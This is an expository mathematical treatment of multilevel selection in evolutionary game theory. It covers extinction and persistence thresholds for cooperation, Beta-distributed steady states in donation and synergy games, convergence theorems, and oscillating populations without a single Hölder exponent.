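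4. Dividing the two bounds shows that the share of groups above δ is at most (B/A) e^({λ[G(1) − G_w] − Θπ(1)}t).

Below the threshold, λ[G(1) − G(0)] is strictly less than θπ(1), so we can keep the exponent in the last step negative by choosing w so small that G_w is almost G(0) and Θ close enough to θ. The share then shrinks exponentially to zero. Since δ can be as small as we like, the whole population approaches full defection.

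When λ = 0.25, the exponent is about 2λ − 1 = −0.5. The share of groups with a cooperator majority should therefore fall by a factor of about e^5, or 148, between t = 10 and t = 20, which matches the table.

### Exactly at the threshold

At λ = λ* the two growth rates are equal and the proof breaks down, because there is no room left for a slightly smaller exponent. The uniform start in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 has an exact answer. At λ = 0.5 the average fraction of cooperators is

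1/t − 1/(e^t − 1)

At the threshold, cooperation still dies out, but far more slowly than below it. The average level of cooperation falls to 0.1 at t = 10 and 0.01 at t = 100. Below the threshold, at λ = 0.25, the average is already below 0.01 at t = 10 and below 0.0001 at t = 20.

Cooney and Mori prove extinction at the threshold under two extra assumptions. The first is that every group with some cooperators earns more than an all-defector group. The second is that the Hölder constant is finite, so that the share within z of full cooperation is at most a constant times z^θ itself. Under these assumptions, the share of groups above δ at time t is at most a constant times

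exp(−λ × [the excess of the average group payoff over G(0), added up from time 0 to t])

If the accumulated excess grows without limit, this bound goes to zero and cooperation dies out. If it stays finite, the excess itself must fall to zero, and the population must approach full defection because only all-defector groups earn as little as G(0).

Both assumptions hold in the donation game when the initial density is uniform or 2(1 − x). The first fails in a prisoner's dilemma with S + T < 2P, where a few cooperators lower a group's payoff below that of an all-defector group. For such a game, Cooney and Mori show only that the average group payoff, also averaged over time, tends to G(0). This would happen under full defection, but it might also happen with a mixture of groups above and below G(0). The second assumption fails for the initial density −ln(1 − x), which has θ = 1 but an infinite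 constant. A direct calculation for the donation game shows that cooperation still dies out from this start, with the average falling like 2/t. Cooney and colleagues state that cooperation dies out at the threshold without listing these conditions.

### When θ is zero or infinite

If some groups contain only cooperators, θ is zero and so is the threshold. These groups stay at x = 1 and multiply at rate λG(1) with no losses, while every other lineage eventually grows more slowly. Cooney and Mori prove that all-cooperator groups take over the population for any λ above zero, provided the other groups have a positive θ of their own. This holds even if mixed groups earn more than all-cooperator groups, because no mixed group stays mixed.

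Suppose that one group in a million is all cooperators and the rest are all defectors. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and with λ as low as 0.1, the cooperative groups become as numerous as the defector groups after about 69 units of time and then take over. This result depends on there being no migration or mutation.

At the other extreme, if no group starts above some level short of full cooperation, θ is infinite and no λ is large enough for cooperation to persist. The population with one group in 1,000 at x = 0.99 was an example. A larger λ would raise the limit on how much that lineage could multiply, but there would still be a limit. θ can also be infinite when some groups start arbitrarily close to x = 1, if their share shrinks faster than any power of z as z approaches 0, as e^(−1/z) does.

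### How much can depend on a few groups?

An obvious objection is that the outcome depends on an arbitrarily small fraction of the starting population, the groups closest to full cooperation. If we remove the millionth of groups closest to full cooperation from the uniform start, θ rises from 1 to infinity, and cooperation dies out however strong competition between groups is. If we instead replace one group in a trillion with an all-cooperator group, θ falls to zero, and full cooperation takes over for any λ above zero. No one could distinguish these cases with a practical sample of the starting population.

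The difficulty is worse in a finite population. If groups have N members, x is always a multiple of 1/N, so a group with any defectors has x of at most 1 − 1/N. θ is therefore zero if some group starts with no defectors, and infinite otherwise. It can take values in between only in the limit of infinitely many, infinitely large groups.

The objection is less damaging over a finite time, because the threshold describes what happens as t goes to infinity. Up to time t, the outcome depends only on groups at least about e^(−π(1)t) away from full cooperation. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and λ = 1, removing the top millionth of a uniform start changes about 2% of the population by t = 10. By t = 20, every group has at most 0.2% cooperators, whereas without the removal the average is still one half. If w_I = 0.001, these times are 10,000 and 20,000 generations. For a real population,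 θ is therefore best read as describing how the starting share of groups thins out toward full cooperation, over the distances that matter in the time available.

Cooney treats θ more loosely, as a measure of how strongly the starting population concentrates near all-cooperator groups, and Cooney and colleagues suggest thinking of it as the inverse of the size of the initial cohort of highly cooperative groups. This works within the family θ(1 − x)^(θ − 1) but can mislead elsewhere. For example, if the starting density is 200(1 − x) between 0.9 and 1, every group has at least 90% cooperators and the average is 93%, yet θ is 2. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and λ = 0.75, this population ends in full defection, while a uniform start averaging only 50% cooperators keeps some cooperation forever. The size of the cohort affects the Hölder constant, which is 100 for the first population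 and 1 for the uniform start, but the constant doesn't enter the threshold.

Cooney and Mori point out that a larger initial cohort of cooperative groups helps cooperation in both simulations and calculations for finite populations. They leave open how far persistence in the equation corresponds to support for cooperation in a finite population. Genetic drift, which the equation leaves out, could reduce the dependence on the tail, because chance can remove a group's last defector, creating all-cooperator groups that did not exist at the start.

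## What mix of groups remains when cooperation persists?

Above the threshold, cooperation persists even though every group with a defector in it keeps moving towards full defection. The population can then reach a steady-state density, in which individual groups keep changing but the distribution of group compositions stays the same.

In the previous section's example, the density is uniform and the game is the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and λ = 1. Groups fall below x = 1/2 at the rate x(1 − x)π(x)u = 0.25, so a quarter of all groups lose their cooperator majority in each unit of time. Groups with a cooperator majority earn more than average, so competition between groups adds 0.25 to their share over the same period. The two flows cancel at x = 1/2 and at every other x.

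### Solving for the steady state

Let f(x) be a steady-state density and Ḡ the average group payoff under it. Setting the time derivative in the equation for u to zero gives

d/dx[x(1 − x)π(x)f(x)] = λf(x)[Ḡ − G(x)]

Write h(x) for x(1 − x)π(x)f(x), the rate at which groups cross x on the way down. Dividing both sides by h(x) separates the variables:

h′(x)/h(x) = λ[Ḡ − G(x)] / [x(1 − x)π(x)]

The left side is the derivative of ln h, and the right side contains only known functions and the number Ḡ. Ḡ depends on f, but one can treat it as an unknown constant, solve for f, and then compute Ḡ.

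The two ends of the scale determine most of the answer. Near x = 1 the right side is approximately −λ[G(1) − Ḡ]/[π(1)(1 − x)]. Integrating this makes h proportional to a power of 1 − x, and f to the same power minus one. The share of groups within z of full cooperation is then proportional to z raised to the exponent

θ = λ[G(1) − Ḡ]/π(1)

which is the Hölder exponent of the steady state. (Two intermediate equations in *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* print Ḡ − G(1) here, which would make θ negative. The paper's final formula for the average payoff has the right sign.) Near x = 0, the same reasoning makes f proportional to x^(ν − 1), with

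ν = λ[Ḡ − G(0)]/π(0)

If either exponent were zero or negative, the total number of groups would be infinite, so Ḡ must lie strictly between G(0) and G(1). Every value in that range gives a steady state, so each λ has a family of steady states.

It is more useful to label the family by θ than by Ḡ, because competition at the two levels leaves θ unchanged. Eliminating Ḡ from the two formulas gives

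ν = {λ[G(1) − G(0)] − θπ(1)}/π(0)

and the full density, in Cooney and Mori's form, is

f(x) = (1/Z) x^(ν − 1) (1 − x)^(θ − 1) (1/π(x)) exp(∫ₓ¹ A(s)/π(s) ds)

where Z makes the total equal 1 and

A(s) = {λ[G(s) − G(0)] + ν[π(s) − π(0)]}/s + {λ[G(s) − G(1)] − θ[π(s) − π(1)]}/(1 − s)

A(s) stays bounded because G and π are smooth. The last two factors are therefore positive and finite everywhere, so only the powers of x and 1 − x determine how the density behaves near x = 0 and x = 1.

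### Why ν must be positive

ν is positive exactly when λ[G(1) − G(0)] > θπ(1), which is the condition for λ to exceed the threshold λ*. The previous section reached this condition by comparing growth rates, and here it appears as the condition for a steady state with exponent θ to exist at all.

In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, ν is zero at λ = 0.5, so the density would have to be proportional to 1/x. As many groups would have between 0.1% and 1% cooperators as between 1% and 10%, and the same would hold for each tenfold lower range without end. The total would be infinite, so no constant could make it equal 1.

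In the formula ν = λ[Ḡ − G(0)]/π(0), the numerator is the rate at which a lineage's share of the population shrinks near x = 0, and the denominator is the rate at which its remaining cooperators disappear. Groups keep arriving near x = 0 from higher x, and competition between groups can remove them only if they earn less than average. When ν lies between 0 and 1, competition removes them, but so slowly that they pile up near full defection.

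### How the starting population picks one steady state

The donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and λ = 2 has a steady state for every θ between 0 and 4. If x is the fraction of cooperators in a group, the steady-state density is 3x² for θ = 1, with an average of 3/4 cooperators. It is 6x(1 − x) for θ = 2, with an average of 1/2, and 3(1 − x)² for θ = 3, with an average of 1/4. A population that starts with exponent θ ends in the steady state with the same exponent, provided its initial Hölder constant is positive and finite.

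The starting distribution affects the outcome only through θ. Two starting distributions from the previous section have θ = 2. The density 2(1 − x) averages 33% cooperators and the density 200(1 − x) between 0.9 and 1 averages 93%, but at λ = 2 both end at 50%. A uniform start, which has θ = 1 and averages 50% cooperators, ends at 75% for the same λ.

This also means that a steady state is not stable against every small disturbance. Suppose the population has settled at 6x(1 − x) and one group in a million is replaced by a group drawn from the uniform density. The mixture then has θ = 1. In the linear equation, the old population grows by a factor of e^(2t), and the newcomers eventually grow by a factor of about e^(3t)/3. The newcomers' descendants make up half the population after about 15 units of time, and in the long run the density becomes 3x². If the newcomers came from a density with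 θ = 3, they would die out.

### The donation game

When π(x) = c and G(x) = (b − c)x, A(s) is zero and the density becomes

f(x) = (1/Z) x^(ν − 1) (1 − x)^(θ − 1), with ν = λ(b − c)/c − θ

This is the Beta(ν, θ) distribution, a standard two-parameter family on the interval from 0 to 1. Luo and Mattingly found it for their model, where it is Beta(λ_L − θ, θ). Its mean is ν/(ν + θ), so the average fraction of cooperators is

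1 − θc/[λ(b − c)]

The table shows populations that start from a uniform distribution (θ = 1), with b = 3 and c = 1. Each population starts with an average of 0.50, and the averages over time come from the exact solution.

| λ | ν | Steady-state density | Average cooperators at t = 2 | At t = 5 | In the steady state | Groups with a cooperator majority in the steady state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
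| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5x^(−1/2) | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 29% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2x | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 75% |
| 2 | 3 | 3x² | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 88% |
| 5 | 9 | 9x⁸ | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 99.8% |

The population settles more slowly when λ is near the threshold. All-defector groups decline relative to the rest at rate νπ(0), which is 0.5 at λ = 0.75 and 9 at λ = 5.

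With θ = 1 the density is highest at x = 0 when λ is below 1 and at x = 1 when λ is above 1. Other values of θ allow more shapes. At θ = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, both exponents are 0.5 and the density is U-shaped. It rises without limit at both ends, and 41% of groups have either fewer than 10% or more than 90% cooperators. When ν and θ are both above 1, the density is zero at both ends and has a single peak at

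x = (ν − 1)/(ν + θ − 2)

With θ = 2 the peak lies at 1/2 for λ = 2 and at 5/6 for λ = 4.

The commonest kind of group can therefore contain only defectors even though cooperation persists. For any π and G, the density is unbounded at x = 0 until ν reaches 1, which happens at

λ = λ* + π(0)/[G(1) − G(0)]

In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 2, cooperation persists above λ = 1, but the distribution of groups still peaks at x = 0, where no one cooperates, until λ exceeds 1.5. At λ = 1.5, a third of all individuals cooperate. Cooney (2019), in *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas*, located this switch for all prisoner's dilemmas, although the paper's summary formula omits the division by G(1) − G(0). π(0) affects which groups are most common, even though it does not affect the threshold above which cooperation persists.

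### The average payoff

Rearranging the formula for θ gives the average payoff in the steady state:

Ḡ = G(1) − θπ(1)/λ

Groups close to full cooperation multiply faster than the average group by λ[G(1) − Ḡ]. But their share falls at rate θπ(1), because they move away from x = 1 and the groups that replace them started in an ever thinner part of the distribution. Their share can stay constant only if the two rates are equal. If Ḡ were lower, these groups would become more common and raise Ḡ.

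Since λ* = θπ(1)/[G(1) − G(0)], the same formula can be written as a weighted average of the payoffs of all-defector and all-cooperator groups:

Ḡ = (λ*/λ)G(0) + (1 − λ*/λ)G(1)

When λ is at the threshold, the average payoff equals that of an all-defector group. At twice the threshold, it is halfway between the payoffs of an all-defector group and an all-cooperator group, and at ten times the threshold it is 90% of the way to the all-cooperator payoff. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1, θ = 1 and λ = 2, the threshold is 0.5. Since λ is four times the threshold, the average payoff is three quarters of the way from 0 to 2, or 1.5.

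In terms of the original payoffs, Ḡ = R − θ(T − R)/λ, so once cooperation survives, the average payoff does not depend on P or S. A lower P makes it easier for cooperation to survive, because it lowers the threshold. S affects how many cooperators there are. In the donation game above, T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, and 75% of individuals cooperate. If S falls to −2, the average payoff is still 1.5 but the share of cooperators rises to 81%, because mixed groups now earn less and it takes more cooperators to reach the same average.

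### Other prisoner's dilemmas

For the game with the synergy term d, where π(x) = c − dx and G(x) = (b − c)x + dx², A(s) is the constant −d(λ + ν + θ). The integral is then elementary, and the density is

f(x) = (1/Z) x^(ν − 1) (1 − x)^(θ − 1) (c − dx)^(−(λ + ν + θ) − 1)

with ν = [λ(b − c + d) − θ(c − d)]/c. At d = 0 the last factor is constant and the Beta distribution returns.

This formula covers every two-player prisoner's dilemma. Subtracting P from all four payoffs changes neither π(x) nor the differences in G(x), and it gives a synergy game with c = P − S, b = T − P and d = R − S − T + P. Here b may be smaller than c, as long as d is large enough to keep R above P. Cooney derived the density in this general form, using different symbols.

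When d is positive, the last factor grows with x and shifts groups towards cooperation. With b = 3, c = 1, θ = 1 and λ = 1, the donation game has a uniform steady state with 50% cooperators on average. Setting d = 0.5 makes the density proportional to x(1 − 0.5x)^(−5) and raises the average to 82%. Part of this increase comes from the threshold falling from 0.5 to 0.2. To separate the two effects, the next table sets λ at twice the threshold in each game, so that the average payoff is always half of G(1).

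| d | Threshold λ* | λ | Payoff of an all-cooperator group | Average payoff | Average fraction of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| −1.5 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

In the last game, groups earn the most when two thirds of their members cooperate, and even a group with 15% cooperators earns about half as much as an all-cooperator group. So a few cooperators are enough to bring the average payoff to the level that the balance near x = 1 requires. The most common groups have only about 8% cooperators. A later section covers such games when λ becomes very large.

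### The convergence theorem

A steady state is only a distribution that would stay the same if the population reached it. The formulas above do not prove that the population gets there. Cooney and Mori proved that it does, under these conditions:

- G and π have continuous derivatives on the interval from 0 to 1.
- Defectors have an advantage in every group, so π(x) > 0, and all-cooperator groups earn more than all-defector groups, so G(1) > G(0).
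- The starting population has a Hölder exponent θ above zero, with a positive and finite Hölder constant C.
- λ is above the threshold.

By the theorem, the average of any continuous function of x over the population then tends to its average under the steady-state density with the same θ. The average fraction of cooperators, the average payoff and the share of groups in any range of x therefore all converge to their steady-state values. The starting population need not have a density. A positive share of groups can start with exactly the same x, and these groups move towards defection while their share of the population shrinks to zero.

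The proof works with the linear equation and follows lineages backwards in time.

1. A group that has composition x at a late time t must have started at a distance of about D(x)e^(−π(1)t) from full cooperation, where D(x) is a fixed function that does not depend on t. In the donation game with c = 1, D(x) = (1 − x)/x.
2. The lineage of this group has multiplied by about E(x)e^(λG(1)t), where E(x) is another fixed function. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, E(x) = x^(2λ).
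3. By the definition of θ, the share of groups that started closer to full cooperation than the distance in step 1 is about C D(x)^θ e^(−θπ(1)t).
4. Combining these, the density of groups near x is approximately e^([λG(1) − θπ(1)]t) times C times −E(x) d/dx[D(x)^θ].
5. Dividing by the total number of groups cancels the exponential and C. The all-defector groups, which multiply only like e^(λG(0)t), become negligible because λ is above the threshold.

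The density of the remaining groups is proportional to −E(x) d/dx[D(x)^θ]. For the donation game, this is x^(2λ − θ − 1)(1 − x)^(θ − 1) up to a constant, which is the Beta density again.

The approximations in steps 1 to 3 hold at each fixed x, and the hard part of the proof is showing that they also hold for totals over all x. This could fail if a noticeable share of groups moved ever closer to x = 0 or x = 1 as t grows. Cooney and Mori rule this out by bounding the integrand, at every time, by a constant multiple of x^(ν − 1)(1 − x)^(θ − 1), or of (1 − x)^(θ − 1) alone when ν is at least 1. Both bounds have a finite integral because ν and θ are positive, so the dominated convergence theorem lets them take the limit inside the integral.

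The condition on C is sufficient but not always necessary. C is infinite for the initial density −ln(1 − x), where the share of groups within z of full cooperation is z(1 − ln z). The logarithm adds a factor in step 3 that grows in proportion to t, but this factor is almost the same for every x and cancels in step 5. The donation game therefore approaches the usual steady state for θ = 1, but more slowly, with an error that shrinks like 1/t. The next section covers initial distributions without a single θ.

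Since π and G need not come from a game, the theorem also applies to other rules of competition. One is the Fermi rule for social learning, in which individuals compare payoffs and tend to copy whoever does better. It replaces π(x) with tanh(sπ(x)/2), where s measures how sensitive individuals are to payoff differences. Because tanh never exceeds 1, the threshold stays bounded as s grows. *A PDE Model for Protocell Evolution and the Origin of Chromosomes* (2021) uses the same family of steady states, with one density for each θ, for protocells, simple compartments that compete with each other while the genes inside them also compete.

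### From solvable games to a general proof

Luo and Mattingly's proof for Luo's model used the exact solution of the replicator equation, which gives D(x) and E(x) explicitly.

Cooney's 2018 paper extended the result to games with T = R + 2 and P = S + 1. Here π(x) = 1 + x, and the replicator equation becomes dx/dt = −x(1 − x²), which is also solvable because x² obeys the same equation as x does in a donation game with c = 2. The synergy formula with c = 1 and d = −1 gives the steady state. This family already included games in which mixed groups earn most, but the method required an exact solution, which most games lack in a usable form.

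In the 2019 paper, Cooney used comparisons instead of exact solutions. In any prisoner's dilemma, π(x) lies between a smallest value k₁ and a largest value k₂, so a group's path lies between the known solutions of dx/dt = −k₁x(1 − x) and dx/dt = −k₂x(1 − x). Cooney used this to prove that θ stays constant at all finite times in any prisoner's dilemma. He also proved that cooperation dies out below the threshold when S + T > 2P, and under a stricter condition when S + T < 2P.

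Comparison gives bounds that are too loose to prove convergence. In the game with c = 1 and d = −1.5, for example, k₁ is 1 and k₂ is 2.5. Over 10 units of time, the two bounds on how close to full cooperation a group must have started differ by a factor of about e^15, or 3 million. For extinction, Cooney avoided this problem by using the fact that a lineage traced far enough back is always near x = 1, where π(x) is almost π(1). This brings the estimated rate as close to π(1) as desired, which is enough to prove extinction when λ is strictly below the threshold, but convergence requires the exact rate. Cooney therefore left as a conjecture that the population converges to the steady state with the same θ as the initial population.

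Cooney and Mori proved the conjecture by separating the exact rate from the error. They wrote the time a group takes to move from one composition to another as an integral and split off the part that grows like 1/(1 − s) near full cooperation, which gives the rate π(1). The remainder contains [π(1) − π(s)]/(1 − s), which stays bounded because π is smooth. Its total contribution therefore tends to a finite limit, which gives D(x). Applying the same step to G gives the rate λG(1) and the function E(x). The proof uses only smoothness and the values of π and G at the two ends, so it doesn't require a formula for a group's path.

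## Does the population always settle into a steady state?

The population does not always settle into a steady state. The convergence theorem in the previous section requires that, in the starting population, the share of groups within a given distance of full cooperation (x = 1) becomes proportional to a fixed power of that distance as the distance shrinks to zero. Some starting populations break this condition, and their average cooperation can rise and fall forever.

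### Starting populations without a single θ

F(z) is the share of groups that start within a distance z of x = 1. A single θ exists if, as z goes to zero, the ratio F(z)/z^Θ tends to zero for every exponent Θ below θ and to infinity for every Θ above it. But nearly cooperative groups may be relatively common at some distances from x = 1 and rare at others, with this pattern continuing at ever smaller distances. For a whole range of Θ, the ratio then keeps returning both to values near zero and to very large values.

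*Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* describes such a population by the two ends of this range, θ₁ and θ₂. For exponents below θ₁, the smaller of the two, the ratio tends to zero, and for exponents above θ₂ it tends to infinity. The paper calls θ₁ the "supremum" exponent and θ₂ the "infimum" exponent because the names refer to the highest and lowest values that the ratio keeps returning to. A high ratio means many groups near x = 1, which corresponds to a small exponent.

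For example, take

F(z) = z^(1.5 + 0.5 sin(ln ln(1/z)))

F rises steadily from 0 at z = 0 to 1 at z = 1, so it can describe a starting population. The sine moves between −1 and 1, so F(z) lies between z² and z and reaches both bounds again and again. The smaller exponent is therefore 1 and the larger is 2. The double logarithm makes the power change very slowly. The power is 2 near z = 0.01, 1.5 near z = 10^(−10) and 1 near z = 10^(−48), and it doesn't return to 2 until z is about 10^(−1,119).

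Competition never smooths out such a pattern, because both exponents stay the same at all finite times. Alexiou and Cooney (2024) proved in *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* that this also holds in a model where groups compete in pairs.

### The average payoff over time

In the linear equation, which leaves out the average payoff, the total number of groups V(t) grows at a rate of λ times the current average payoff. The running average of the payoff, from time 0 to time t, is therefore

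ln V(t)/(λt)

Estimating V(t) is enough to find the running average, even if the population never settles. Cooney and Mori use this to prove a theorem for any starting population in which both exponents are positive. In the long run, the highest value that the running average keeps returning to is

G(1) − θ₁π(1)/λ

and the lowest is

G(1) − θ₂π(1)/λ

If either value is below G(0), G(0) takes its place. Each expression is the steady-state formula for the average payoff, with θ replaced by one of the two exponents.

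In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, π(1) = 1, G(1) = 2 and G(0) = 0. With exponents 1 and 2 and λ = 2, the two values are 1.5 and 1. The running average in the example swings between them for ever. The groups that matter at time t are those that started within about e^(−t) of full cooperation, where F has the power 1.5 + 0.5 sin(ln t). The running average is therefore close to

1.25 − 0.25 sin(ln t)

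Because t appears only through its logarithm, a full swing that begins at time t ends at about 535t (exactly, e^(2π)t).

| Time t | Starting distance from x = 1 that matters | Power of z at that distance | Running average payoff, λ = 2 | Running average payoff, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 10^(−48) | 1 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| 2,580 | 10^(−1,119) | 2 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 12,600 | 10^(−5,460) | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.01 |
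| 59,600 | 10^(−25,900) | 1 | 1.50 | 0.67 |

At λ = 0.75 the theorem gives 0.67 for the highest value and 0 for the lowest, since 2 − 2/0.75 is negative. The upper value is right, but the lower one is slightly too low for this example. No group in this game earns less than 0, so the payoff accumulated since the start can never fall. It reaches about 120 by t = 244 and then barely grows until about t = 12,600, when the running average is down to 0.01 and the next rise begins. The theorem's proof bounds V(t) at certain times without counting lineages that multiplied earlier and have since turned to defection, but their descendants still add to the total. The theorem's lower value is therefore a lower bound in general, and some populations never reach it. The example does reach it at λ = 2.

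The population swings more widely than its running average. At any late time, the example looks almost like a steady state, with a θ that matches how steeply F falls at the distance that matters at that time. This steepness ranges from 0.79 to 2.21, slightly past the two exponents at either end. At λ = 2, the average fraction of cooperators is about 80% at t = 51, 45% at t = 1,170 and 80% again at t = 27,200.

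No real population could show these slow swings. In a group of a billion members, the smallest possible defector share above zero is 10^(−9), and this limit starts to matter at about t = 21, long before the first swing is over. But the example shows that the equation allows such swings, so no general convergence theorem is possible.

### Why such a population cannot converge

If the distribution of groups converged to a fixed distribution, the average payoff and its running average would converge too. The running average in the example never settles, so the distribution can't either. Cooney and Mori apply this argument to every starting population whose two exponents differ, if λ is above the threshold for the smaller exponent. Below that threshold, the population converges to full defection.

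A single θ doesn't guarantee convergence either. Suppose that

F(z) = z[1 + 0.5 sin(ln(1/z))]

This population has θ = 1, but F(z)/z keeps oscillating between 0.5 and 1.5, so it has no single Hölder constant. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and λ = 2, the running average payoff settles at 1.5, as it would from a uniform start. The average fraction of cooperators cycles between about 67% and 83% instead of settling at 75%, and each cycle takes 2π, or about 6.3, units of time.

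These cycles have a constant length because the groups that matter at time t started about e^(−t) from full cooperation, where ln(1/z) is about t. As time passes, the population's behavior follows its starting pattern at a steady pace, from groups further from x = 1 to groups closer to it. This can happen in less extreme populations, since the first three cycles don't require any group with a defector share below about 10^(−8). But the starting population still needs a regular pattern across many scales, and it isn't obvious what would produce one.

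### Extinction or weak persistence

Cooney and Mori prove a simpler result that holds for all starting populations with positive exponents, however irregular. The threshold depends on the smaller exponent:

λ* = θ₁π(1)/[G(1) − G(0)]

Below this value, the population converges to full defection. Above it, cooperation persists weakly, meaning the average fraction of cooperators keeps returning above some fixed positive level. In the oscillating example, for the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.5, the same as for a uniform start. Cooperation also dies out at exactly λ = 0.5, because F(z) is never more than z.

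The proof of extinction is the one for regular populations. That proof needs only an upper bound on the share of groups near x = 1, and the smaller exponent provides one. Persistence follows from the time-average theorem:

1. Above the threshold, the running average payoff keeps returning close to a value above G(0).
2. This would be impossible if the current average payoff eventually stayed close to G(0), so it must also keep rising well above G(0).
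3. A population of nearly all defectors has an average payoff close to G(0), so at those times cooperators must make up more than some fixed fraction.

In the donation game, the average payoff is (b − c) times the average fraction of cooperators, so the argument implies that this fraction keeps returning at least close to 1 − θ₁c/[λ(b − c)]. For the oscillating example at λ = 0.75, that value is one third.

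The smaller exponent sets the thresholds even though nearly cooperative groups are much rarer than z^θ₁ at most distances. A lineage of such groups needs only one long enough opportunity to multiply, and these opportunities recur at the distances where the groups are relatively common.

### What weak persistence does not guarantee

The idea of persistence comes from models of interacting species. *A chemostat model with variable dilution rate due to biofilm growth* (2024) traces it to work by Herbert Freedman, Paul Waltman, Thomas Gard and others on whether a species survives in the long term. There are several versions, which *Persistence and periodic solutions in systems of delay differential equations* (2020) defines side by side. Applied to cooperators, they are:

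- **Weak persistence:** the average fraction of cooperators keeps returning above some positive level.
- **Strong persistence:** after some time, the fraction stays above a positive level.
- **Uniform persistence:** the fraction eventually stays above the same positive level from every starting population that contains cooperators.

The oscillating example has strong persistence at λ = 2, where the fraction of cooperators eventually stays above about 44%, but only weak persistence at λ = 0.75. In the weak case, cooperators make up about 47% of the population at t = 51, fall below one in 10^900 by t = 5,600, and return to 47% by t = 27,200. The next decline is even deeper. In any real population, cooperation would have ended during the first decline.

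Strong persistence can fail even when λ is above the thresholds for both exponents. For example, suppose groups start in separate clumps, where a share e^(−1) of groups has a defector fraction of e^(−1), a share e^(−2) has a defector fraction of e^(−2), and so on for e^(−4), e^(−8) and each further doubling. The remaining groups are all defectors. The exponents are again 1 and 2, so the thresholds in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 are 0.5 and 1.

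At λ = 2, the clump that started at e^(−64) dominates the population from about t = 40, and nearly all its members cooperate until shortly before t = 64. Defectors then take over the clump. The next clump, which started at e^(−128), is still almost fully cooperative, but it is too rare to dominate until about t = 80. At t = 77, fewer than one in 100,000 individuals cooperate. By t = 100, almost everyone cooperates again, but another decline follows after t = 128, and it is longer and deeper. So above both thresholds, the running average payoff stays above G(0), but the fraction of cooperators at a given moment can still fall arbitrarily close to zero.

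Uniform persistence fails for every λ, even among regular starting populations. With λ = 2 in the same game, a start with θ = 3.9 settles at 2.5% cooperators, and a start with θ of 4 or more loses all of them, so no positive minimum level of cooperation holds for every start. *Uniformly persistent systems* (Butler, Freedman and Waltman, 1986) gives conditions under which weak persistence implies uniform persistence. The implication fails for the multilevel selection equation because the tail of the starting population near x = 1 permanently affects the outcome.

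Cooney and Mori nevertheless regard weak persistence as the more natural measure of whether cooperation survives, since it applies to any starting population. They suggest it may also be useful for models with more than two strategies, where steady states are harder to find, and propose looking for similar thresholds in models with drift, migration or groups that split and merge.

### Where do oscillating populations concentrate?

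As λ grows, steady states concentrate on groups that earn the same payoff as an all-cooperator group (discussed in the next section). Cooney and Mori leave open whether populations that never settle also concentrate on such groups in some sense.

The time-average theorem answers part of this question. If the larger exponent is finite, the running average payoff eventually falls short of G(1) by at most about θ₂π(1)/λ, which shrinks to zero as λ grows. In a game where all-cooperator groups earn more than any other group, the average can be close to G(1) only if most groups are close to full cooperation most of the time. In the oscillating donation-game example with b = 3 and c = 1, defectors average at most about 5% of the population over time when λ = 20.

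The argument doesn't work if some mixed groups earn more than all-cooperator groups. In the synergy game with b = 3, c = 1 and d = −1.5, an all-cooperator group earns 0.5, and so does a group with one third cooperators. An average payoff of 0.5 could come from a population concentrated at either composition, or from a mixture of groups that earn more and groups that earn less. The theorem gives only the average, so we can't use it to determine which case holds.

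## Can strong competition between groups produce the best outcome for groups?

Strong competition between groups produces the best possible payoff only in games where no mixed group earns more than a group of cooperators. The long-run average payoff, G(1) − θπ(1)/λ, rises with the strength of competition between groups, λ, but never exceeds G(1), the payoff of an all-cooperator group. If some mixed group earns more than G(1), the population falls short of the best outcome however large λ is. Cooney and colleagues call this the shadow of lower-level selection, because the advantage of defectors inside groups still limits the population's payoff.

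### Two kinds of prisoner's dilemma

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the group payoff is 2x, so all-cooperator groups earn the most. As λ grows, the average payoff approaches 2 and nearly everyone cooperates.

The synergy game with b = 4, c = 1 and d = −2 is different. Its payoffs are T = 4, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, so a cooperator and a defector earn 3 between them, while two cooperators earn only 2. The two functions are

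π(x) = 1 + 2x

G(x) = 3x − 2x²

A group with three-quarters cooperators earns 1.125, the most any group can earn, while an all-cooperator group earns 1. From a uniform start, cooperation persists when λ is above 3, and the average payoff is then 1 − 3/λ. The table compares the steady states of the two games from this start.

| λ | Donation game: average cooperators | Synergy game: average cooperators | Synergy game: average payoff | Synergy game: payoff as a share of the best possible |
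|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 21% | 0.50 | 44% |
| 12 | 96% | 34% | 0.75 | 67% |
| 30 | 98% | 44% | 0.90 | 80% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 49% | 0.99 | 88% |
| Limit as λ grows | 100% | 50% | 1 | 89% |

In the synergy game, the population gathers around x = 1/2 rather than the best mix of 3/4. A group with half cooperators earns 1, the same as an all-cooperator group. The groups also become more alike as λ grows, with the standard deviation of x across groups falling from about 0.12 at λ = 30 to about 0.04 at λ = 300.

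### Where the population gathers

In any two-player game of this kind, the graph of G(x) is a parabola, which is symmetric around its peak. Call the best mix x*. Full cooperation lies a distance 1 − x* above the peak, so the other composition with the same payoff lies the same distance below it, at

x* − (1 − x*) = 2x* − 1

As λ grows, the population concentrates at this point. Earlier work showed only that the most common kind of group approaches it, but *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* proves that the whole distribution does.

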